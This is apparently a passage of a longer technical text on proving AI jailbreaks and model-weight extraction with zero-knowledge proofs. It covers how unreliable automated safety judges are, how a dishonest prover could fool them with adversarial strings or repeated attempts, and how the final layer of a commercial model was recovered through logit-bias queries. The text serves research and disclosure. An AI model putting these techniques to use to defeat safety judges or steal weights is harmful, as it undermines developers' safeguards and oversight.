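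People can disagree about a jailbreak even when they know what the model wrote. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight other models could write the same code, so the company considered the jailbreak minor. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Moussouris said the model had only been asked to do ordinary code repair. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

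At the start of this dispute, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. A proof might have helped then, but it could not have settled the main question of whether the output mattered.

### The statement

The public part of the statement has five items:

- C, a commitment to the model's weights and any hidden instructions
- D, the decoding rule, which determines how the model chooses each token
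- q₁, …, qₙ, the questions
- J, the judge, which scores each answer
- τ, the score an answer must exceed

The witness is a secret template t, which is the reusable part of the prompt, and the answers y₁, …, yₙ. The statement is:

> I know t and y₁, …, yₙ such that, for each i, the model in C produces yᵢ from t and qᵢ under rule D, and J(qᵢ, yᵢ) > τ.

A one-off jailbreak only has to work on one question (n = 1), while a universal jailbreak uses the same template for every question. The statement must also specify how the template is combined with each question, since otherwise the prover could write a different prompt for each one and would not need a universal template.

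Since the template is secret, a dishonest prover could write the harmful answers into it and instruct the model to repeat them. The judge would score the output as harmful, although it would contain nothing the prover hadn't supplied. Limiting the template's length makes this harder, especially if there are many questions. Choosing the questions only after the prover has fixed the template also helps.

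### A forbidden word

The most exact predicate checks for a fixed string. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, counted an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". This definition can't be wrong, so any failure must come from enforcement. The researchers trained three models to avoid the word, and all three did so on every ordinary test question. Against prompts designed to defeat the training, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training stopped those prompts from working, but with new prompts the models again avoided the word less than 9% of the time.

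A proof circuit can check for a word by comparing a few bytes at each position in the output, so proving this kind of attack would take almost no more computation than proving the model's run. The proof would be good evidence that a defence doesn't work, but it would not show that the attack could hurt anyone.

An exact predicate also makes the attack easy to block. Kim and colleagues found that a filter that rejects any output containing "purple" completely solves the problem of keeping a model from outputting the word, and that output filters nearly solve several real safety benchmarks because those benchmarks also use simple definitions. A developer who receives a proof could run J on every answer before sending it and stop the attack without learning the prompt. Whether this is practical depends on how much computation J requires and how many harmless answers it would block.

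For real harms, Kim and colleagues expect a gap between a defence's definition of unsafe output and the outputs that are actually unsafe. An attacker looks for harmful text that the definition leaves out, while a dishonest prover would look for harmless text that it counts as unsafe.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

Most jailbreak research uses an automated judge. Some judges are classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers, and others are general language models with written instructions for scoring, called a rubric. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared one classifier and three small language models with the majority verdicts of three people on 596 answers. The published rates imply these counts:

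| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 7 of 270 (3%) | 52 of 326 (16%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 of 270 (35%) | 41 of 326 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223 of 270 (83%) | 3 of 326 (1%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 254 of 270 (94%) | 2 of 326 (1%) |

A judge that flags harmless answers lets a dishonest prover succeed, and one that misses harmful answers stops an honest prover. The classifier would accept nearly every real jailbreak, but also about one harmless answer in six. Qwen2.5-7B would rarely accept a harmless answer, but it would reject five out of six real jailbreaks. Gao did not tune the language models' instructions, so better wording might reduce the number of harmful answers they miss.

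*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, found a similar trade-off. The classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based judge made far fewer such mistakes, but agreed poorly with people on answers from two of the five models tested.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 answers and the same rubric. The share of answers they classed as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models accounted for most of the disagreement, because they usually classed compliant answers as evasive. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B classed none as compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge 78% of the time because most of the answers were clear refusals. A respectable agreement score therefore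 doesn't show that a judge can recognise a successful attack.

The remaining judges still differed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8, depending on the set of answers.

A prover would most like to use small judge models like the ones that failed, because the proof has to cover the judge's run as well. But size alone doesn't determine reliability. One of the better judges in Bin Safi's tests, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. However, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the proof would have to cover those tokens too.

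### Human graders

The researcher could leave the automated judge out of the proof, prove only that the model produced a particular answer from a secret prompt, and then have people grade the answer. This takes less computation, and people can notice nonsense that an automated judge would accept.

Disclosing the model's answer may reveal, through the answer's form, what kind of prompt produced it, and nobody should publish a working answer to a question about weapons. Only a small group of trusted graders could read such an answer, so the public would have to trust their verdict. The developer's own staff could act as graders, but a researcher who distrusts the developer might object.

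People also disagree when they grade answers. In Bin Safi's study, two people who rated the same answers gave the same label 85% of the time on one set and 79% on the other. In Gao's study, two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 answers that an automated judge had misclassified. All 80 were harmful, and in two of the disagreements an annotator had been misled by the same harmless opening sentence that caused the judges' errors. Graders can correct some of these mistakes by discussing their disagreements, but a fixed judge inside a proof can't.

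### Why secrecy makes a judge's mistakes worse

In ordinary research, readers can check the answers and reject any that the judge scored wrongly. A zero-knowledge proof hides the answers and the prover chooses which one to use, so the prover could use a wrongly scored answer and readers couldn't tell. The flaws in Google's quantum simulator caused the same problem. Anyone who could read Ryan's false circuit would have seen the trick, but the proof hid the circuit.

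*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human verdicts on answers from attacked models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was unusually difficult because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. But a dishonest prover would also submit only flagged answers, so the sample is a good model of a proof.

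The researchers found that many attacks seem more successful than they are because they exploit the judge's mistakes. Attacks that make many attempts at each question, up to 10,000 in one case, are especially prone to this. Even an honest researcher can be misled by keeping whichever answer the judge scores highest.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and that its mistakes are independent. If a prover without a working jailbreak collects 500 harmless answers, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is

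> 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. The prover needs 100 attempts on average, but has to prove only the one that passed. With a judge that accepts 16% of harmless answers, like the classifier in Gao's test, six attempts would be enough on average. As with the randomised addresses on the MSP430 chip, the finished proof does not show how many attempts the prover made.

The judge must wrongly accept no more than about one harmless answer in 500 million to keep the chance of a lucky pass in 500 attempts to one in a million. None of these studies comes close to testing a judge to that accuracy.

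A prover can also attack the judge deliberately. Verifiers need to know exactly which judge the statement refers to, so for a public proof the judge's weights are normally public. Gao used the HarmBench classifier's weights to search for short strings of text that changed its verdict. Adding these strings to 30 answers that the classifier had confidently and correctly labeled harmful made it label 21 of them harmless. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys many other attacks on judges.

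Gao's attack hides harm, but a dishonest prover needs to make harmless text look harmful. The prover could run the same search for the opposite verdict, though Gao did not test this. The prover would then have to make the model output the resulting text, which may be easy if the text is harmless and the template can ask the model to repeat it.

Requiring several different judges to agree would help. Two judges that each accept 1% of harmless answers would both accept only 0.01% if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since Bin Safi found that small models from four companies failed in the same way. An interactive proof protects better against luck, because the verifier can choose the question and the model's random seed after the prover commits to a template.

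### Proving that an attack works on most questions

A single answer is weak evidence of how often an attack works. To make a broader claim, the prover can use the method from Google's proof. The program uses a hash of the secret, in this case the template, to draw questions at random from a long public list, and the proof shows that the judge accepted the answer to each.

Suppose the claim is that the template works on more than half of the list. A template that works on half or less passes k questions in a row with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ. To reduce this to 2⁻¹²⁸, the usual standard for security against grinding, the prover must prove 128 successful answers in a row. At two to four minutes per answer, this would take roughly four to nine hours on one GPU, plus the time to prove the judge's verdicts.

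Using far fewer questions could be unsafe, because a cheating prover doesn't have to run the model again for every attempt. The prover can run the model once on each question in the list and note which ones work. If the hash also covers a number that has no effect on the model, the prover can then keep changing that number until it draws only questions that work. This would take about a trillion hashes with 40 questions, which a GPU can compute in minutes, but about 2¹²⁸ hashes with 128 questions.

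An honest prover may need to do the same thing on a smaller scale. A template that works on 90% of the list passes 128 questions in a row with a probability of

> 0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 1/720,000.

The prover can find a suitable draw with about 720,000 hashes, which takes less than a second. The statement could instead allow some failures, for example by requiring at least 289 successes on 340 questions. A template that works on half the list would still have less than a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing, and one that works on 90% would pass more than 99% of the time. But the prover would have to prove 340 answers instead of 128.

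An interactive proof would need far fewer. If the verifier draws the questions after the prover commits to the template, 20 successes in a row reduce a cheating prover's chance of passing to about one in a million, as in the game with the coloured balls.

All these figures measure how often the judge accepts an answer. If the judge also accepts 16% of harmless answers at random, a template that really works on only about 40% of the list will get half of its answers accepted:

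> 0.405 + 0.595 × 0.16 ≈ 0.5.

The claim "works on more than half" then becomes "works on more than about 40%", which might still be worth knowing. But if the prover can deliberately fool the judge, even 128 successes might include no harmful answers.

### Correct instructions

Suppose somebody asks a model how to open the toy lock without the password. A judge that checks whether the model complied would accept both the correct answer, "Type any nine letters", and a wrong one, "Type any eight letters". Schwinn and colleagues told their human labellers to judge answers the same way, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Checking compliance is a reasonable way to test whether a model refuses, but it does not measure how dangerous the model's answers are.

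Some jailbreaks produce answers with little useful content, as Gao notes in describing earlier work. This may be less of a problem with the newest models if the finding stated in the title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) holds generally.

Correctness is easiest to check when the answer is an exploit for a program, because the proof can run the target on the model's suggested input and test whether the attack succeeds. For the lock, the nine letters would pass and the eight letters would fail. This predicate would be as exact as those for compiled programs, but the prover would have to prove a run of the target as well as a run of the model.

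No calculation can check instructions for making a weapon in the same way. A rubric could list the facts that a correct answer must contain, but the rubric is part of the public statement, so it would reveal the dangerous information. A developer could keep the rubric private and publish only its hash. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer's claim that the rubric describes real harm, and an outside researcher could not run the judge to make a proof.

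### What an attacker gains

Even correct instructions may add little to what a search engine or another model would provide. Anthropic has proposed a draft 0-to-4 scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor scores zero overall.

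One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, since the example assumes that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so any predicate that depends only on the prompt and the answer would give the same result for both.

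A statement could include a comparison, such as that three named models refuse the same question when asked plainly. But that would not show that no prompt would get an answer from them, or that no other tool can answer. A proof of exploit can show that something is possible with a single example, but showing that an attacker has no other way to get an answer would require ruling out every alternative. Anyone investigating this needs to see the answer.

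Reviewers can also raise the scale's final score if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability, so keeping the prompt secret can lower a jailbreak's severity score.

### One-off and universal jailbreaks

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a range of harmful behaviour, but they define the range differently. In a 2024 test of prototype safety filters, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions.

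Proving that a jailbreak meets these definitions is easy once the list of questions is fixed, because the proof has to cover only five or ten answers and needs no random sampling. But the result applies only to those questions, and the template could contain advice specific to each one.

People can still disagree about borderline cases. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a 2025 contest with eight levels paid a total of $55,000 to four teams. One team used a universal jailbreak, two used several separate jailbreaks, and the fourth used one the organisers called "borderline-universal". A predicate fixed before the contest would have had to classify that jailbreak as either universal or not.

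Different definitions also produce different counts. The bounty company 0DIN counted 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June 2026, while Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal one. Both could be correct, because a jailbreak can work without being universal. In response to another published attack on the model, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By that standard, getting the model to continue after it has refused is not enough.

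### How bounty programs check jailbreaks now

Developers verify jailbreak reports by reading the prompt and trying it. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty but asks researchers to email it enough detail to replicate them. In 2025, Anthropic announced an invitation-only program that offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks. Since July 2026, researchers have also been able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review through HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for many companies.

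OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program opened in April 2026 with a $25,000 reward for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five questions in a new chat without triggering the moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent, with GPT-5.6 as the next model in scope. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Its ordinary security bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

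OpenAI's rules would translate fairly well into a formal statement, since they specify the number of prompts, the number of questions and the starting point. The difficult parts are the judge and the moderation system. Outsiders can't run the moderation system, so a proof that the prompt did not trigger it would need OpenAI's cooperation or an attested session with the live service.

A developer has little reason to ask for such a proof. It can rerun a prompt in seconds, and it needs the prompt to find out why its safeguards failed. The researcher has more to gain, because a proof could establish that the jailbreak works before the developer sees it and decides on a reward. But the developer would still decide whether the jailbreak counts as universal and how much to reward a partial success.

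Posting a proof publicly might also break a program's rules. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until the company has confirmed it in writing. This policy covers software flaws, but a similar rule for jailbreaks would prohibit a public proof, because the proof reveals that an attack exists.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak. The nearest systems prove related statements about language models. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, can prove the score that a secret model achieves on public text, but a jailbreak proof for an open model needs to hide the text instead of the model. The forbidden-word test would be the easiest to build first, because it needs no judge and existing systems can already prove that an open model produced a whole answer.

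## Proving that a model was extracted without releasing its parameters

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its secret parameters or to build a copy of it. Publishing the recovered parameters would prove the extraction, but would also give them to everyone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals. A high-fidelity attack aims for a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input. A high-accuracy attack only needs a copy that performs as well on some task. Their own attack was high-fidelity and recovered one layer of parameters almost exactly.

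### How scores reveal the last layer

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden state, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer, a matrix W, turns the hidden state into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. W therefore has l rows and h columns, and l is usually much larger than h. In LLaMA 65B, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192.

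Suppose a model has only four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its last layer is

```
     1   0
W =  0   1
     1   1
     1  −1
```

A prompt with the hidden state (3, 1) produces the scores (3, 1, 4, 2), one with (1, 2) produces (1, 2, 3, −1), and one with (2, −1) produces (2, −1, 1, 3). An outsider sees only the scores, but can tell that the third list is the first minus the second. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore 2, the same as the hidden width.

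The outsider also has the last layer in disguise. Written as columns, the first two lists form a matrix M:

```
     3   1
M =  1   2   =  W × G,   where  G =  3  1
     4   3                           1  2
     2  −1
```

The outsider does not know G and cannot learn it from further queries, because a model with M as its last layer and suitably adjusted hidden states would give exactly the same scores. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that modern models give every hidden state the same length just before the last layer. An attacker can use this to narrow G down to an unknown rotation, but no further.

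Real scores contain rounding errors, so the attacker counts only the directions in which the lists of scores vary substantially. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, this count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, rather than raw scores, and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token. If a token has a log-probability of −1 after a bias of 10, and the reference token has −3, the token's original score was 8 below the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every token's score, apart from a shared constant that does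 not matter.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

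OpenAI, which had approved the tests, confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layer with the real one. With the best choice of G, the typical error was at most 0.0007. To protect the weights, they did not extract the layers of the other three models. They also withheld the two GPT-3.5 widths at OpenAI's request and deleted all data from the attack.

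The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it would hold about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

Outsiders were still able to estimate the withheld widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated that the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo was at most about 4,650, and guessed 4,096 because widths are often powers of two.

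Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its service after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited queries that combined a bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible.

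### Extraction since 2024

Most commercial services have since removed the bias setting and now show only the log-probability of the token the model chose, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Not all services are this restrictive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports getting log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 services reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists an OpenAI interface that returns up to 20 log-probabilities per token.

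Ellis and colleagues can still estimate a model's width from single log-probabilities. They sample repeatedly from many prompts until they have scores for the same set of tokens after each prompt. Across 32 open models, the average error was 23%, and the estimate was exact for four. The method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack.

Deeper layers are much harder to extract. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered the approximate directions of an inner layer's weights with 8,193 queries. But they worked on small image models and could send numbers directly into that layer, which a chatbot's users cannot do. Some inner parameters may be impossible to recover from outputs. Khilar could freely change 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one inner matrix of a toy model without affecting any output.

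### Why the statement needs a reference

"I know the last layer of model X" is not yet a statement that a proof circuit can check. In a proof of exploit for the toy lock, the target program is public, so the circuit can run it. Here the target is itself the secret. Without something to compare it with, a stolen matrix looks the same as a made-up one. A usable statement has this form:

> I know a matrix M, with at most k columns, that matches the reference R for model X to within an error of ε.

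Without a limit on columns, the 4 × 4 identity matrix would match every model with four tokens, because it can produce any list of four scores. Setting k to the exact width would reveal the width, which OpenAI wanted to keep secret. Setting k to a larger round number hides the width but weakens the claim.

The error bound also has to be strict, because a random matrix with 8,192 columns already accounts for about a quarter of the variation in lists of 32,000 unrelated scores. But a bound that is too strict would exclude honest researchers whose methods are less precise. Carlini and colleagues' best method recovered scores to about 23 bits of precision, while their method for services that show only one log-probability recovered them to about 6.

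### The developer's commitment as the reference

A developer may have published a commitment to its weights so that it can prove which model answered a request. Wang's system, for example, uses such a commitment as a public input to each layer's proof. This kind of commitment also covers W, so it seems an ideal reference.

A researcher cannot use it without the developer, though, because proving something about the committed matrix requires the exact committed data, and the researcher has only W × G with small errors. The researcher could publish a commitment to M and send M privately to the developer, who already has W and so learns no new parameters. The developer could then prove to everyone else that the two committed matrices match.

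A dishonest developer could avoid embarrassment by committing to some other matrix and showing that M does not match it. To prevent this, the developer should have to make the commitment before the researcher's report and prove that some of the service's real answers came from the committed weights.

A dishonest researcher could get M from a leak or copy the weights from the developer's computers, and would pass the test as easily as someone who extracted them through queries. Even with a better reference, the proof would show that the prover has the layer but not how they got it.

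### Attested answers as the reference

The researcher can use an attested session to show what the service returned, which doesn't require the developer's help. The researcher then proves that every attested list of scores is a weighted sum of M's columns.

A prover could cheat by fitting a matrix to known answers. Someone who had seen only the scores (3, 1, 4, 2) could claim that the four-token model has a width of 1 and that M is that single column. That matrix fits the known scores but not (1, 2, 3, −1). Any 4,096 lists of scores fit some matrix with 4,096 columns, so proving that a matrix fits them would establish nothing. More answers do not help if the prover chooses the prompts, because 100 prompts repeated thousands of times give at most about 100 independent lists.

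*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on zero-knowledge proofs of a model's accuracy. A developer who knew the test data in advance could prepare a model that scored over 99% on it but under 30% on new data from the same source, and the proofs were still valid. The remedy is to use test data that is independent of the model. For an extraction claim, the researcher should publish a commitment to M first, and a hash of that commitment could then select the test prompts.

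Only the test needs attested sessions, and it takes far fewer queries than a full extraction. For a model of width 4,096, the researcher has to collect slightly more than 4,096 scores for a test prompt. At four scores per query, 4,200 scores take 1,050 queries, whereas a full extraction takes millions. But the service has to accept biases and return log-probabilities together, a combination that OpenAI and Google restricted.

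The answers should remain secret, because anyone who obtained 4,096 independent lists could form M from them and so learn the parameters that the proof is supposed to protect. The public statement should contain only the notary's signed commitments to the answers.

A model's scores can also serve as a kind of signature. Because the hidden states all have the same length, the scores lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse that differs for each model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, suggest that developers give this ellipse to a trusted third party, who could use it to check whether a list of scores is genuine. This is a stronger test than checking that the list is a weighted sum of M's columns, because anyone who has M can invent such sums, but inventing lists on the ellipse is much harder. Finlayson and colleagues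 estimate that the queries needed to find the ellipse would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation alone would take thousands of years by current methods.

### Why a matrix is cheap to check

To show that a list of scores fits M, the prover supplies the weights of the sum as part of the witness, and the circuit multiplies them by M. For a model the size of LLaMA 65B, this takes about 262 million multiplications (32,000 × 8,192). Running the whole model on 1,000 tokens takes about 65 trillion, roughly 250,000 times as many. At the speed of Mac'n'Cheese, with one gate per multiplication, the matrix check would take 37 seconds, while proving the full run would take months.

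The matrix check can use shortcuts similar to those that newer proof systems have for the full run. For example, the random test for matrix products lets the circuit check 100 lists together. The prover also supplies the rounding differences, and the circuit checks that each is within ε, which adds 3.2 million range checks for 100 lists. The proof does not need softmax, a judge or an integer version of the model.

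### Predicting answers to fresh questions

A researcher can often show that they have M without a zero-knowledge proof. As *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* explains, once someone has M, h scores from a new answer are enough to calculate all the others. In the four-token model, the third score is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. A verifier could choose a prompt, send it to the service, and tell the researcher only that the first two scores are 5 and 3. A researcher who has M could then calculate that the others are 8 and 2. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the researcher would have to predict about 96,000 scores, which nobody could do by guessing.

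If the verifier revealed the prompt, a cheat could send it to the service and report the answer as a prediction. Keeping the prompt secret may not be enough, because researchers have trained models that can reconstruct a prompt from log-probabilities. The verifier can prevent this by adding together random multiples of several answers. For example, twice (3, 1, 4, 2) plus five times (1, 2, 3, −1) is (11, 12, 23, −1), which still follows both rules. The verifier gives out 11 and 12 and expects 23 and −1. A random mixture almost certainly doesn't match any real answer, so the cheat has no prompt to look for.

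A few such challenges reveal very little about M, and the verifier could have bought the same scores from the service. The method works only while the verifier can get scores from somewhere. Like the game with the coloured balls, it convinces only the verifier who takes part.

Having the developer confirm the extraction privately is even simpler, and it was enough in 2024. OpenAI already had the weights, so a zero-knowledge proof would have had nothing to hide from it. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI's word, but it had little reason to falsely confirm a theft. A public proof would be most useful if the developer denied the extraction, since a denial would be harder to interpret.

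The developer should confirm the extracted weights as well as the width, because someone could guess a width of 2,048 or 4,096 without any attack but could not guess millions of weights to within 0.0007.

### Copied behaviour and the distillation disputes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledges. The same post accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). A Chinese industry expert replied that distillation is common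 practice and that the accusations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

In September, a US government advisory made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, though *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. OpenAI accused Moonshot on September 30, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

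These disputes are about where training data came from. A developer's logs can show that certain accounts collected answers, but not how the account owners used those answers. Comparing the finished models does not show this either. Suppose somebody proved in zero knowledge that a secret model agrees with Claude on 90% of a set of arithmetic questions. Any two models that each get 95% of the questions right must agree on at least 90%, even if neither developer has ever used the other's model. Models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same public text or from the same third model.

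A general threshold can also miss real copying. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes copying a model's overall abilities from copying a particular skill. A developer who distilled only Claude's programming ability might produce a model that answers most other questions differently from Claude.

Experiments confirm that resemblance is a poor guide to which model another was distilled from. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues, including a researcher at OpenAI, distilled small models from known teachers and tried to identify the right teacher from four candidates. When the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, all six direct measures of similarity or likelihood gave the wrong answer every time. Several of the same measures were right every time when the teacher was Llama 3.3.

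The researchers did much better by comparing each model with an earlier version of itself. Suppose a model's average prediction error on teacher A's answers falls from 1.5 to 1.0 between versions, while its error on teacher B's falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The new version still predicts B's answers better, but it has improved more on A's, so A is the more likely teacher. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 distilled models. However, it needs a suitable earlier version, and in their tests the researchers assumed a single teacher used in the last stage of training. Real models are often descended from one another, so the apparent teacher may only share an ancestor with the real one.

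A proof of distillation would have to show how the copy was trained. The witness would include attested answers from the original model, and the circuit would check the training run that turned those answers into the copy's weights. That would take far more computation than checking a stolen matrix, and only the copier could produce the proof.

Developers can also plant a watermark, a secret pattern of behaviour that a copy may inherit. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, a system that lets an owner prove that a model contains their watermark without revealing the input that triggers it. Such a proof would be better evidence of copying than general resemblance, because an independent model is unlikely to respond to the secret trigger in the same way. But Rawat and colleagues note that further training can often weaken or remove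 watermarks, so a model could still be a copy even if no watermark is found.
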